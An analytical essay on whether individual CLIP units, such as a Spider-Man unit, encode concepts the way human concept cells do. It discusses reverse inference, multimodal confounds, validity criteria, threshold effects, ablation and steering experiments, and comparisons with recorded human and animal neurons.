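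*Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* argues that a model that fails to predict brain activity is clearly not equivalent to the brain, but that successful prediction isn't enough to show equivalence. In the hippocampus, even a failure to predict activity is hard to interpret, because the noise ceiling across all hippocampal voxels was about zero.

### Reverse inference in brain imaging

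Neuroscientists have studied a similar inference for years. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) describes how researchers often see activity in a brain area and conclude that a mental process is occurring because earlier studies found the same area active during that process. He calls this "reverse inference". As a deduction, it commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it rained because the street is wet.

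Reverse inference can still provide evidence if the area is active mainly during that process. Poldrack measured this for Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe associated with language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19 per cent) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8 per cent). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.3, so activity in the area raises the probability that a comparison involved language from 0.50 to 0.69. By a common convention, a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence.

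To calculate the same ratio for CLIP, researchers would need a set of models that they had searched for concept units and scored for brain similarity. They cannot use Choksi and colleagues' fifteen models for this, because the study did not examine the models' units.

Poldrack also found that smaller regions gave stronger evidence. The ratio was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide, probably because a large region takes part in more processes. A score for a whole layer has a similar problem, since many of the layer's thousands of units could be responsible for a good match.

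Researchers also make inferences from models to the brain, which risks circular reasoning. Guest and Martin (2023) examine such arguments in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*. For example, *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* identifies an average of 141 out of 1,090 electrode sites as places where the brain seems to combine vision and language, because multimodal models predicted activity there better. It would be circular to use the match with those sites as evidence that the models combine vision and language as the brain does.

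### Does controlling for multimodality remove what we are looking for?

A defender of the inference can reply that multimodality is part of what makes a unit a concept detector, not a confound. Choksi and colleagues define concept cells as neurons that fire for a concept "regardless of the modality", so a unit that responds to photographs of spiders but not to the word "spider" would not qualify. On this view, researchers who control for multimodality remove the property they want to detect. Similarly, if a drug lowers blood pressure by relaxing the arteries, a study that compares only patients whose arteries are equally relaxed would miss that effect.

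The most serious objection to treating multimodality as a confound is that cross-format invariance is part of what makes a unit a concept detector. I think this is right about individual units, but the matched comparisons control for how the model was trained, and units with the same training can respond differently. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes visual neurons that respond strongly to parts of an image and hardly at all to text, text neurons that do the reverse, and multimodal neurons that respond to both. CLIP has a unit for the letters "-ing" as well as the Spider-Man unit. Both had the same training and belong to a layer with a single brain-similarity score, so we can't use the training or the score to determine which of them encodes a concept.

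The reply is weaker if multimodal training is what makes units invariant. There are then two possibilities:

- Captions produce invariant units, and these units improve the match with the brain.
- Captions produce invariant units and also improve the match in some other way.

If the invariant units improve the match, captions and concepts are not competing explanations, because the captions would have worked by teaching concepts. Comparing matched models trained with and without captions cannot show whether the invariant units are responsible, because it measures the total effect of captions. But where captions make almost no difference, as in high-level visual cortex on average, any benefit from the invariant units must be small or cancelled out by another effect.

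To separate the two possibilities, researchers need to change how units respond without changing the training. They can do this with Hufe and colleagues' "dyslexic" versions of CLIP, which keep the original training but are much less sensitive to written words. Researchers can also adjust the effect gradually by changing how much the word-reading heads attend to the image. They could then compare the brain-similarity scores of the original and dyslexic versions.

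They would need more than photographs, however. Liu and colleagues developed a version of their method that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output for images without text. This version therefore barely changes how the network processes an ordinary photograph. If the photographs in Choksi and colleagues' study contained little writing, the modified network would get almost the same score as the original, even though words influence it much less.

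Both methods apply to Vision Transformers, not to the ResNet version of CLIP in the hippocampus study, but the same reasoning applies to any network. A score based on photographs cannot directly reflect how units respond to names. Training on captions might still improve that score by making units respond similarly to different photographs of the same thing.

### Separating training from invariance

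A model can have multimodal training, units with cross-format invariance, both, or neither. For each case, the table gives the closest known example and the scores that two simple hypotheses predict. The first hypothesis is that multimodal training improves the match regardless of the units, and the second is that only invariant units improve it.

| Multimodal training | Invariant units | Closest example | Score if training matters | Score if invariant units matter |
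|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | CLIP RN50x4, which contains unit 244 | High | High |
| Yes | No | CLIP trained on images without writing | High | Low |
| No | Yes | A text-only language model connected to a vision-only network | Low | High |
| No | No | Inception v1, an older image classifier | Low | Low |

Both hypotheses predict that CLIP will outscore Inception, so comparing those two models cannot distinguish between them. That requires models with either multimodal training or invariant units, but not both. Henson (2006) recommends a similar strategy for brain imaging, which he calls "forward inference," where researchers look for qualitatively different patterns of activity that can tell competing theories apart.

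In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) came close to producing multimodal training without invariant units. They found writing in about 55 per cent of the images in LAION-2B, a public dataset of nearly two billion image-caption pairs. For about 60 per cent of those images, the caption repeated at least one of the words. A network can therefore match many images with their captions using only the written words.

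They removed the images in which a program had detected writing, selected about 107 million of the remaining image-caption pairs and trained a new CLIP model on them. To test how well the model recognized written words, they drew single words on plain backgrounds and measured the similarity it assigned between each image and a caption containing the same word. The average similarity was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP.

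The smaller dataset probably does not explain this difference. A model trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs scored 0.268 on the reading test, although it classified only 17.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 52.6 per cent for the new model. Multimodal training can therefore produce a network that recognises objects fairly well but reads poorly. But Lin and colleagues did not examine single units, and their filter missed some writing, so a few units might still respond to both a picture and its name.

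*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) provides the best candidate for invariant units without multimodal training. It studies a system in which a single linear layer connects BEIT, a vision network trained only on images, to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. Only the linear layer was trained on images with captions. The layer's output made no more sense as words than random vectors did, so the translation from images to words seems to happen inside GPT-J.

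Some of GPT-J's units respond to particular things in images and make related words more likely in the caption. For example, one responds to horses and promotes words such as "racing" and "ponies". Switching off the 6,400 units that contributed most to a word in the caption reduced that word's probability by 80 per cent on average. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect.

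This shows that a unit can link images to words even if most of the system never learned from the two together. The linear layer did learn from captions, so the example is imperfect. The experiments tested which words the units promote, not whether the same units respond when GPT-J reads those words, so they do not establish cross-format invariance.

The Inception example is also uncertain, because Goh and colleagues say that earlier vision models may contain multimodal neurons that nobody has found.

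Neither Lin and colleagues nor Schwettmann and colleagues compared their models with the hippocampus. Making that comparison with both photographs and written names would test the two hypotheses much more directly than adding another vision-only model to the existing comparison.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists face a related problem when they work out what a test measures. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes measuring several traits, each by several methods. Different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). Without both checks, two tests might agree only because they use the same method.

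In one of their examples, a study of schoolchildren, peer ratings of courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74. But peer ratings of courtesy had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The close agreement between the ratings therefore came more from how the researchers measured the traits than from the traits themselves.

Choksi and colleagues used only one method, photographs, so a match between a model and the hippocampus could depend on something specific to photographs. For convergent validity, the model would also have to match the hippocampus when the input is a name, and the responses to a photograph of something would have to agree with the responses to its name.

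Discriminant validity is a problem too. Campbell and Fiske describe a test of "social intelligence" that failed because its parts were related to general mental alertness at least as closely as to each other. The multimodal models have a similar difficulty, since their advantage appeared in the fusiform gyrus as well as the hippocampus.

Campbell and Fiske also note that the distinction between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to measure. A tendency to agree with every question distorts most personality tests, but it is what a test of acquiescence should detect. Similarly, if researchers want to know whether a unit responds across formats, cross-format invariance is the trait, and they should not control for it. If they want to know whether the unit encodes Spider-Man, invariance is necessary but not sufficient, because CLIP's "yellow" unit also responds to both pictures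 and words. Multimodal training is a confound in both cases, because it is a property of the whole model that could produce a high score whatever the unit does.

### A more modest defence

A defender could give up the claim about unit 244 and argue only that a good match makes it more plausible that the model contains some concept code. This is reasonable, and it gives some indirect support to the claim about the unit. Let $C$ mean that the model contains a concept code. A unit cannot encode a concept unless $C$ is true, so if the score is relevant to the unit only through $C$,

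$$P(U\mid S)=P(C\mid S)\,P(U\mid C).$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $P(C)$ is 0.6 and that half of models with a concept code have the unit. The probability that the model has the unit is then 0.30. Suppose also that a high score has a probability of 0.8 with a concept code and 0.3 without one. A high score then raises $P(C)$ to 0.8 and the probability of the unit to 0.40. Even if the scans made us certain that the model had a concept code, the probability of the unit would be only 0.50, and raising it further would require evidence about the unit itself.

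The same high score adds even less evidence for CLIP, because its units' responses to both pictures and words are already good evidence of a concept code. If $P(C)$ starts at 0.95, the score raises it only to 0.98, and the probability that the unit is a concept detector rises from about 0.48 to 0.49.

The modest defence is more useful for models that nobody has examined closely. Poldrack suggests that reverse inference can help researchers find hypotheses even when it cannot confirm them. If an unfamiliar network matched the hippocampus well for both photographs and names, it would be a sensible place to look for concept units.

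## Which tests can show that a CLIP unit encodes a concept?

Neuroscientists have criteria for answering the same question about brain responses. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) groups them under sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality, all of which apply to a CLIP unit.

Their running example is a brain response that might represent whether an apple is ripe. Let $s$ be the feature of interest (ripeness), $r$ the response, and $n$ any other feature, such as the apple's colour. For unit 244, $s$ could be whether an image is about Spider-Man, $r$ the unit's activation, and $n$ the format of the image. Entropy, $H$, measures how uncertain we are about a variable, and mutual information, $I(s;r)$, measures how much knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about the other. Then

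$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)},\qquad \text{invariance}=1-\frac{I(n;r\mid s)}{H(r\mid s)}.$$

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance each run from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is high if we can infer from the unit's activation whether the image is about Spider-Man. Specificity is high if little else changes the activation. Invariance is high if the image's format has no further effect on the activation once we know whether the image is about Spider-Man.

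Functionality means that the rest of the system uses the response. This is a causal claim, so the best evidence comes from changing the response and measuring the effect on the system. Pohl and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers stimulated motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys and shifted the direction of motion that the monkeys reported.

*Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) points out that these criteria are matters of degree. The results also depend on which other features researchers consider. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red, a response to red will look like a response to ripeness. A fair test of unit 244 therefore needs pictures of red and blue costumes that aren't Spider-Man's, and of Spider-Man in black.

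Researchers also have to fix the label before they start. Unit 244 responds to spiders, which are false alarms if the label is "Spider-Man" but correct responses if it is "spiders and Spider-Man". With the narrower label, the tests would be:

| Criterion | Test | Result for the label | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Show images of Spider-Man chosen without looking at the unit's activation | The unit responds to most of them | It misses most of them |
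| Specificity | Show a very large random sample of images | Nearly all strong activations involve Spider-Man | Many involve other things |
| Invariance | Show photographs, drawings and names that played no part in choosing the label | Activation is similar across formats | Activation follows one format, or the spelling |
| Functionality | Switch the unit off, then raise its activation | CLIP's output changes for Spider-Man and little else | Nothing changes, or many concepts change together |

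### Why false alarms matter for rare concepts

Suppose a concept appears in one image in 10,000, and we say that the unit fires when its activation passes a threshold. The table shows what two thresholds would do with a million images:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the concept | 100 | 100 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Correct firings | 90 | 30 |
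| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Share of firings that are correct | 8% | 75% |
| Share of concept images missed | 10% | 70% |
| Sensitivity, by Pohl and colleagues' formula | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Specificity, by Pohl and colleagues' formula | 0.07 | 0.58 |

At the lower threshold, the unit fires for nine in ten of the images that show the concept, but 92 per cent of its firings are false alarms, because even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces many errors across almost a million images without the concept. At the higher threshold, three out of four firings are correct, but the unit misses 70 per cent of the images that show the concept.

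Pohl and colleagues warn that doctors use "sensitivity" and "specificity" differently. In medicine, sensitivity is the hit rate, and specificity is the share of negative cases correctly classified as negative. The lower threshold has a specificity of 99.9 per cent by the medical definition but 0.07 by Pohl and colleagues' formula, because false alarms cause most of the variation in whether the unit fires.

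The two columns could describe the same unit. It would seem fairly precise to a researcher who looked only at its strongest activations, and sensitive to one who looked only at images of the concept. A fair report would give both rates at many thresholds, especially since the next layer of CLIP receives the full activation value rather than a yes or no.

This test also needs a lot of images. At the higher threshold, researchers would expect only one false alarm in 100,000 images.

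### How to score a label

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 proposed methods for scoring how well a label fits a unit. They found that most could not reliably distinguish a correct label from one that was too broad or too narrow.

In one example, a unit responds to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A common test checks only whether the label fits the images that activate the unit. It gives perfect scores to both "pet" and "animal". The reverse test, which checks whether the images that fit the label activate the unit, gives perfect scores to both "pet" and "dog". A better measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of images that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these. It gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

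Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. They started with a correct label and either removed half of the images it applied to or added an equal number of wrong ones. A useful score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. The last three penalise both misses and false alarms.

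Most of the failures came from rare concepts. In the example with a million images, a unit that never fired would be useless, yet it would be correct for 99.99 per cent of them, compared with 99.90 per cent for the unit with the lower threshold. The IoU is 0 for the unit that never fires, 0.08 for the lower threshold and 0.27 for the higher one.

The choice of images also affects how well a score separates correct from incorrect labels. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores on units whose function they already knew, such as the output units of a classifier. Correlation separated the labels best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, but this fell to 0.66 when half the images were among those that activated the unit most strongly. The best-known evidence on CLIP's units, such as the Trump unit, also relies heavily on strong activations. Researchers would therefore need to weight each range of activation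 by how often it occurs before using such data to score a label.

Another problem is that CLIP itself can be used to choose the labels. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) uses CLIP-Dissect, a program that labels units automatically. It uses CLIP to score how well each word in a long list fits each image, then gives a unit the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's activations. In a CLIP model, an average of 309 units per layer matched a word well enough for the researchers to trust the label.

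Testing a CLIP unit with CLIP-Dissect is circular, because CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match pictures to concepts. Suppose CLIP misclassifies a dog with "trash" written across it as a waste container. A "waste container" unit might respond to the picture, and CLIP-Dissect might match the picture to the same concept, so the error would raise the unit's score. Labels from people would avoid this problem.

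### Testing invariance

The screening procedure for patients would work on CLIP with few changes:

1. Show CLIP about a hundred varied pictures and keep the units that respond to exactly one.
2. Show new pictures of the same thing, and its written name as an image.
3. Show the names of the other 99 things as a control.
4. Count how many of the units respond to the right name and how many to a wrong one.

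If researchers used a similar threshold for a response, they could compare the result with Niediek and colleagues' 27 per cent for human neurons. They could also repeat the test with thousands of sets of pictures. It would be good evidence of cross-format invariance if units responded to the right name much more often than to wrong ones, and evidence against it if they responded to both equally often.

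Tests are especially informative when they use formats that played no part in choosing the label. For unit 244, these might include a toy, a child's drawing and handwriting. Tests with names can also distinguish a response to meaning from a response to spelling. A unit that encodes Spider-Man should respond more to "Peter Parker", which refers to him without containing the word "spider", than to "spider plant", which contains the word but refers to something else.

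A failure is harder to interpret. Unit 244 might fail to respond to Spider-Man's name in Japanese only because CLIP recognizes Japanese text poorly. Pohl and colleagues make a similar point about the brain. If a neuron responds to something through one sense but not another, the brain could be representing that thing separately for each sense.

Researchers can also put the picture and the word in conflict. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, adapted the Stroop task, in which people try to name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. They wrote ten colour words in ten ink colours, which gave 90 images in which the word and ink differed. CLIP matched 97.8 per cent of these to the right word but only about 20 per cent to the right ink colour. When they scrambled the letters into nonsense words,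 about 78 per cent of CLIP's answers matched the ink. CLIP can therefore detect the colour, but a readable colour word usually outweighs it.

Teker and colleagues tested the whole model, but the same images could test CLIP's "yellow" unit. Let $x_{\text{ink}}$ be 1 if the ink is yellow and 0 otherwise, and let $x_{\text{word}}$ be 1 if the word is "yellow". Researchers could then fit

$$r=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{ink}}\,x_{\text{ink}}+\beta_{\text{word}}\,x_{\text{word}}.$$

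Two large coefficients of similar size would show that the unit responds to yellow in both formats. If only $\beta_{\text{word}}$ were large, the unit would be responding to the written word "yellow" rather than the colour, at least in these images. The test can separate the two because ink colour and word vary independently. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) uses the same principle to search for selective units in CLIP, using 500 artificial images that combine shapes and colours at random.

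The number of units found to respond to both formats also depends on how a test defines a match. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, studied features that a sparse autoencoder had found in LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. They used another model to describe the images that most activated each feature and, separately, the text that most activated it. A feature counted as multimodal if the similarity between the two descriptions met a threshold when measured with both CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN. Of 249 features, 223 passed with a threshold of 0.7, 132 with 0.8 and only 23 with 0.9.

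The image and text descriptions were not independent either. The model that wrote them was given the accompanying text when it described the images, and the accompanying images when it described the text. The descriptions could therefore agree even if the feature responded to different things in each format. Testing features on pictures and names of the same things would be more direct.

### Removing the object from the image

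Researchers can also test whether a unit's activation depends on the object it supposedly detects. *LINE* (2026) used a generative model to edit objects out of photographs while leaving the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano reduced the activation of one ResNet-50 unit almost to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. This makes it unlikely that the units were responding only to the background.

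However, editing a concept out of an image does not always remove it from a network's embedding. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports a test that replaced the parts of images showing certain concepts, such as the sea and freight in pictures of ships. The models still assigned 96 per cent of the edited images to their original class. The concepts also remained in the embeddings, apparently because the networks inferred them from context.

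Suppose researchers edit Spider-Man out of a picture and leave a giant web between two skyscrapers. If unit 244 stays active, it is not a good detector of his presence, though it could still represent a broader topic that includes him.

### Switching a unit off or on

Researchers ablate a unit, or switch it off, by replacing its activation with zero or its average. If unit 244 encodes Spider-Man, ablating it should make CLIP match pictures of him less closely to captions about him, but should barely change how CLIP treats pictures of Batman. It should also weaken the Spider-Man matches more than ablating other units does.

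Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe earlier successes with switching units on or off. In a network that classifies scenes, switching off one "snow" unit reduced accuracy for ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent. In a network that generates pictures of churches, switching off 20 "tree" units removed more than half of the tree pixels. Switching on "door" units added doors in plausible places but not in the sky, so their effect depended on the rest of the picture.

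Ablation is less informative in CLIP because many units carry overlapping information. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* reports that switching off a single unit reveals little because others compensate for it. The researchers measured this compensation by ablating all the units in one layer of a Vision Transformer. The model still classified 52.3 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly when later layers could adjust. Accuracy was 29.6 per cent when the researchers removed only the layer's contribution through later attention heads and did not let those heads adjust.

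A unit could therefore encode a concept and still be unnecessary. If switching off unit 244 had no effect, CLIP would not need the unit but might still use it. A large effect limited to Spider-Man would be much easier to interpret.

Sometimes researchers have to switch off thousands of units to see an effect. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), they tried to disrupt the concept "dog" in InstructBLIP, a model that describes images. Switching off 20,000 of the 239,616 units in its vision encoder reduced the match between its descriptions and the pictures, as scored by CLIP, by 31 per cent. Switching off 70 of the 9,216 units in the module between the vision encoder and the language model had almost the same effect. Switching off 8 per cent of the vision encoder's units probably affects much more than how the model processes dogs, so the result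 is not evidence that those units are dog detectors.

The opposite test is to raise a unit's activation. Goh and colleagues did this for emotions, and researchers could do the same for unit 244 with a blank image. If the unit encodes Spider-Man, the scores for "Spider-Man" and "Peter Parker" should rise more than those for "Batman" or "costume". However, an extreme activation could put the network in a state that no real image would produce. Lanza and colleagues, for example, set features to nearly 20 times their average activation. The test would be more convincing with values that the unit reaches on real images.

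### When groups and directions work better

Groups of units can help locate an object even when each unit is ambiguous. In the study of second-order effects, a typical unit had a significant effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images, but these could include both yachts and convertible cars. When the researchers averaged the activation maps of the 200 units most relevant to an object, they correctly classified 78.1 per cent of pixels as object or background, compared with 76.5 per cent for the best earlier method they tested. Averaging presumably helps because the units all respond to the object but differ in what else they respond to.

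The researchers also showed that these unrelated associations affect how CLIP classifies pictures. They found the units that best distinguished two classes, listed other words associated with those units, and generated pictures that included what those words named. CLIP mistook 22.7 per cent of the resulting dogs for deer, compared with 0.3 per cent when the units were chosen at random. For other pairs of classes, the method succeeded only 5 to 8 per cent of the time. A unit can therefore pass the test of functionality without being specific to one concept.

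A direction that combines many units can work better than any one of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* adjusted one autoencoder feature at a time in the CLIP encoder that LLaVA uses to process images. When LLaVA was given a white image and asked for a love poem, raising a "pencil" feature made the poem more and more about pencils. Lowering a "knife" feature made LLaVA stop mentioning the knives in a photograph while it still described the strawberries and the chopping board. A concept detector should have this kind of selective effect.

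They then repeated the test with 1,000 features and asked LLaVA to name what it saw in one word. The average similarity between that word and the images that most activated the feature rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, it was 0.185 for a random class name and 0.283 for the correct one. CLIP calculated these similarities, so the test was partly circular. They did not adjust CLIP's original units in the same way, so the experiment shows that directions can work but doesn't show that single units would fail.

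Teker and colleagues reliably changed CLIP's preferences by moving an image's embedding along directions for words, but directions for ink colours were far less effective. Researchers therefore need to test whether a concept has a usable direction, just as they need to test whether a unit encodes it.

### Comparing units with single neurons

Brain data would be more useful if researchers compared individual units with individual neurons. Several sets of recordings are already available:

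- *A human single neuron dataset for object recognition* contains 1,204 neurons from the amygdala and hippocampus, recorded while patients viewed ten ImageNet pictures from each of 50 categories. Another 512 neurons cover ten categories with 50 COCO pictures each.
- Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A human single-neuron dataset for face perception*, provide 2,082 neurons from the same two areas, recorded with photographs of faces.
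- *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie*, with its 2,286 neurons, is free to download from DANDI Archive's *SUMMER* (2025).

Researchers could use the ImageNet recordings to look for CLIP units whose activations follow a neuron's responses. The layer that contains unit 244 has about 2,560 units, which makes about 3.1 million possible pairs with the 1,204 neurons. About 3,100 of these pairs would pass a threshold of p < 0.001 by chance, so researchers would have to choose pairs using some of the pictures and test them on others. Cao and colleagues did something similar with feature maps when they checked whether neurons that preferred a region of the map for COCO pictures also preferred it for ImageNet pictures.

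A useful control would be to rotate the layer, so that each new unit is a random mixture of the original ones. If these mixtures matched the neurons just as well on new pictures, the original units would have no special resemblance to neurons. Even a successful match would be limited evidence that a unit encodes a concept, because the participants saw no names and the ImageNet categories are kinds of object rather than individuals. The film shows the same people from many angles, but CLIP may have no unit for its actors.

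The human neurons are also disputed as a standard for judging CLIP's units. A match with a neuron is only as informative as the evidence about what that neuron encodes. Feucht doubts that CLIP's units are analogous to the Halle Berry neuron, and notes that Gabriel Kreiman, who helped discover that neuron, now questions that line of research.

The best experiment would therefore present pictures and written names separately, to both patients and CLIP. The scans used in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* come close, since they include responses to both sentences and pictures. But the concept's name appeared beside every picture, so a similar response to the picture and the sentence could have come from the name alone.

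Researchers could also measure how closely CLIP matches the brain before and after removing its multimodal neurons. They would learn little from removing only unit 244, because it would account for 0.04 per cent of the average squared distance between stimuli if all 2,560 units varied equally and independently. They would have to remove many multimodal neurons together, then compare the result with that of removing the same number of equally active units that respond to only one format.

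These experiments could give the following results:

| Experiment | Result for concept units | Result against them |
|---|---|---|
| Match CLIP units with released neurons | Pairs still match on new pictures, and better than rotated units do | The matches disappear, or rotated units match equally well |
| Show pictures and names to patients and CLIP | A paired unit and neuron respond to the same picture and its name, but not to other names | They match only for pictures |
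| Remove multimodal neurons and recalculate the score | The match between pictures and names falls more than after removing other units | It falls by the same amount |
| Repeat the tests on matched models | Only the model trained with captions has units that match neurons for both pictures and names | A vision-only model matches equally well for pictures, and neither matches for names |

The first two experiments test individual units, while removing multimodal neurons tests them only as a group. If the vision-only model also matched neurons for names, this would show that captions are unnecessary but would not be evidence against the units. None of these results would show that CLIP uses a unit, so researchers would still need to switch the unit off or raise its activation.

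Single-neuron recordings can also show how far to trust brain scans. The DANDI Archive's *Multimodal single-neuron, intracranial EEG, and fMRI brain responses* (2024) contains such recordings and fMRI scans from a study in which 20 participants watched an eight-minute film. Researchers could check whether the models that best match scans of the hippocampus also best match its neurons. If they don't, a good match with scans would be weak evidence about a whole layer of a model, and weaker still about a single unit.

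### Can CLIP describe what neurons encode?

Some researchers now use models that combine vision and language to describe biological neurons in words. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, did this for 438 neurons in a macaque's primary visual cortex (V1) and 205 in V4, a later visual area. They used "digital twins", networks trained to predict each neuron's responses, and tested each neuron as follows:

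1. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet pictures through the digital twin and picked the 15 predicted to excite the neuron most and the 15 predicted to excite it least.
2. Gemini, a language model that also accepts images, captioned these pictures and summarised what the neuron seemed to prefer.
3. An image generator produced new pictures from the summary.
4. The digital twin predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to them.

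For 96.1 per cent of the V4 neurons, the new pictures produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random pictures did so for only about 10 per cent. This is a strong test of whether the description names something that excites the digital twin, but the researchers did not show the new pictures to the monkeys. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that tests with generated images tend to favour labels that are too narrow. For example, pictures of red apples could strongly excite a neuron that responds to any round red object, which would make "red apple" seem like the right label.

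In *Can neurons speak?*, Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues (2026) trained a network to convert the activity of neurons in mice watching films into CLIP's representation of the current frame. LLaVA then described the scene. For a section of film not used in training, the descriptions had an average similarity of 0.367 to captions of the real frames, compared with 0.020 for random strings of words.

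The method does not work well for individual neurons, despite the paper's title. A random caption scored about 0.28, and the descriptions scored higher only when they were based on about 30 neurons from V1 or 50 to 100 from other visual areas. Descriptions based on the hippocampus never scored higher than a random caption, however many neurons the researchers used. This isn't evidence against concept cells in people, because the mice watched passively and the hippocampus may carry little information about what is on the screen.

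CLIP also limits what this method can discover. The network learned to produce CLIP representations, and the researchers used CLIP features to work out what different types of neuron contributed. If CLIP links two things that the mouse's brain keeps separate, the descriptions of the neurons may link them too. It would be circular to label neurons this way and then cite their resemblance to CLIP's units as evidence that the units encode concepts. To avoid this, researchers could have people label the stimuli, then test the labels on new recordings from the same neurons.
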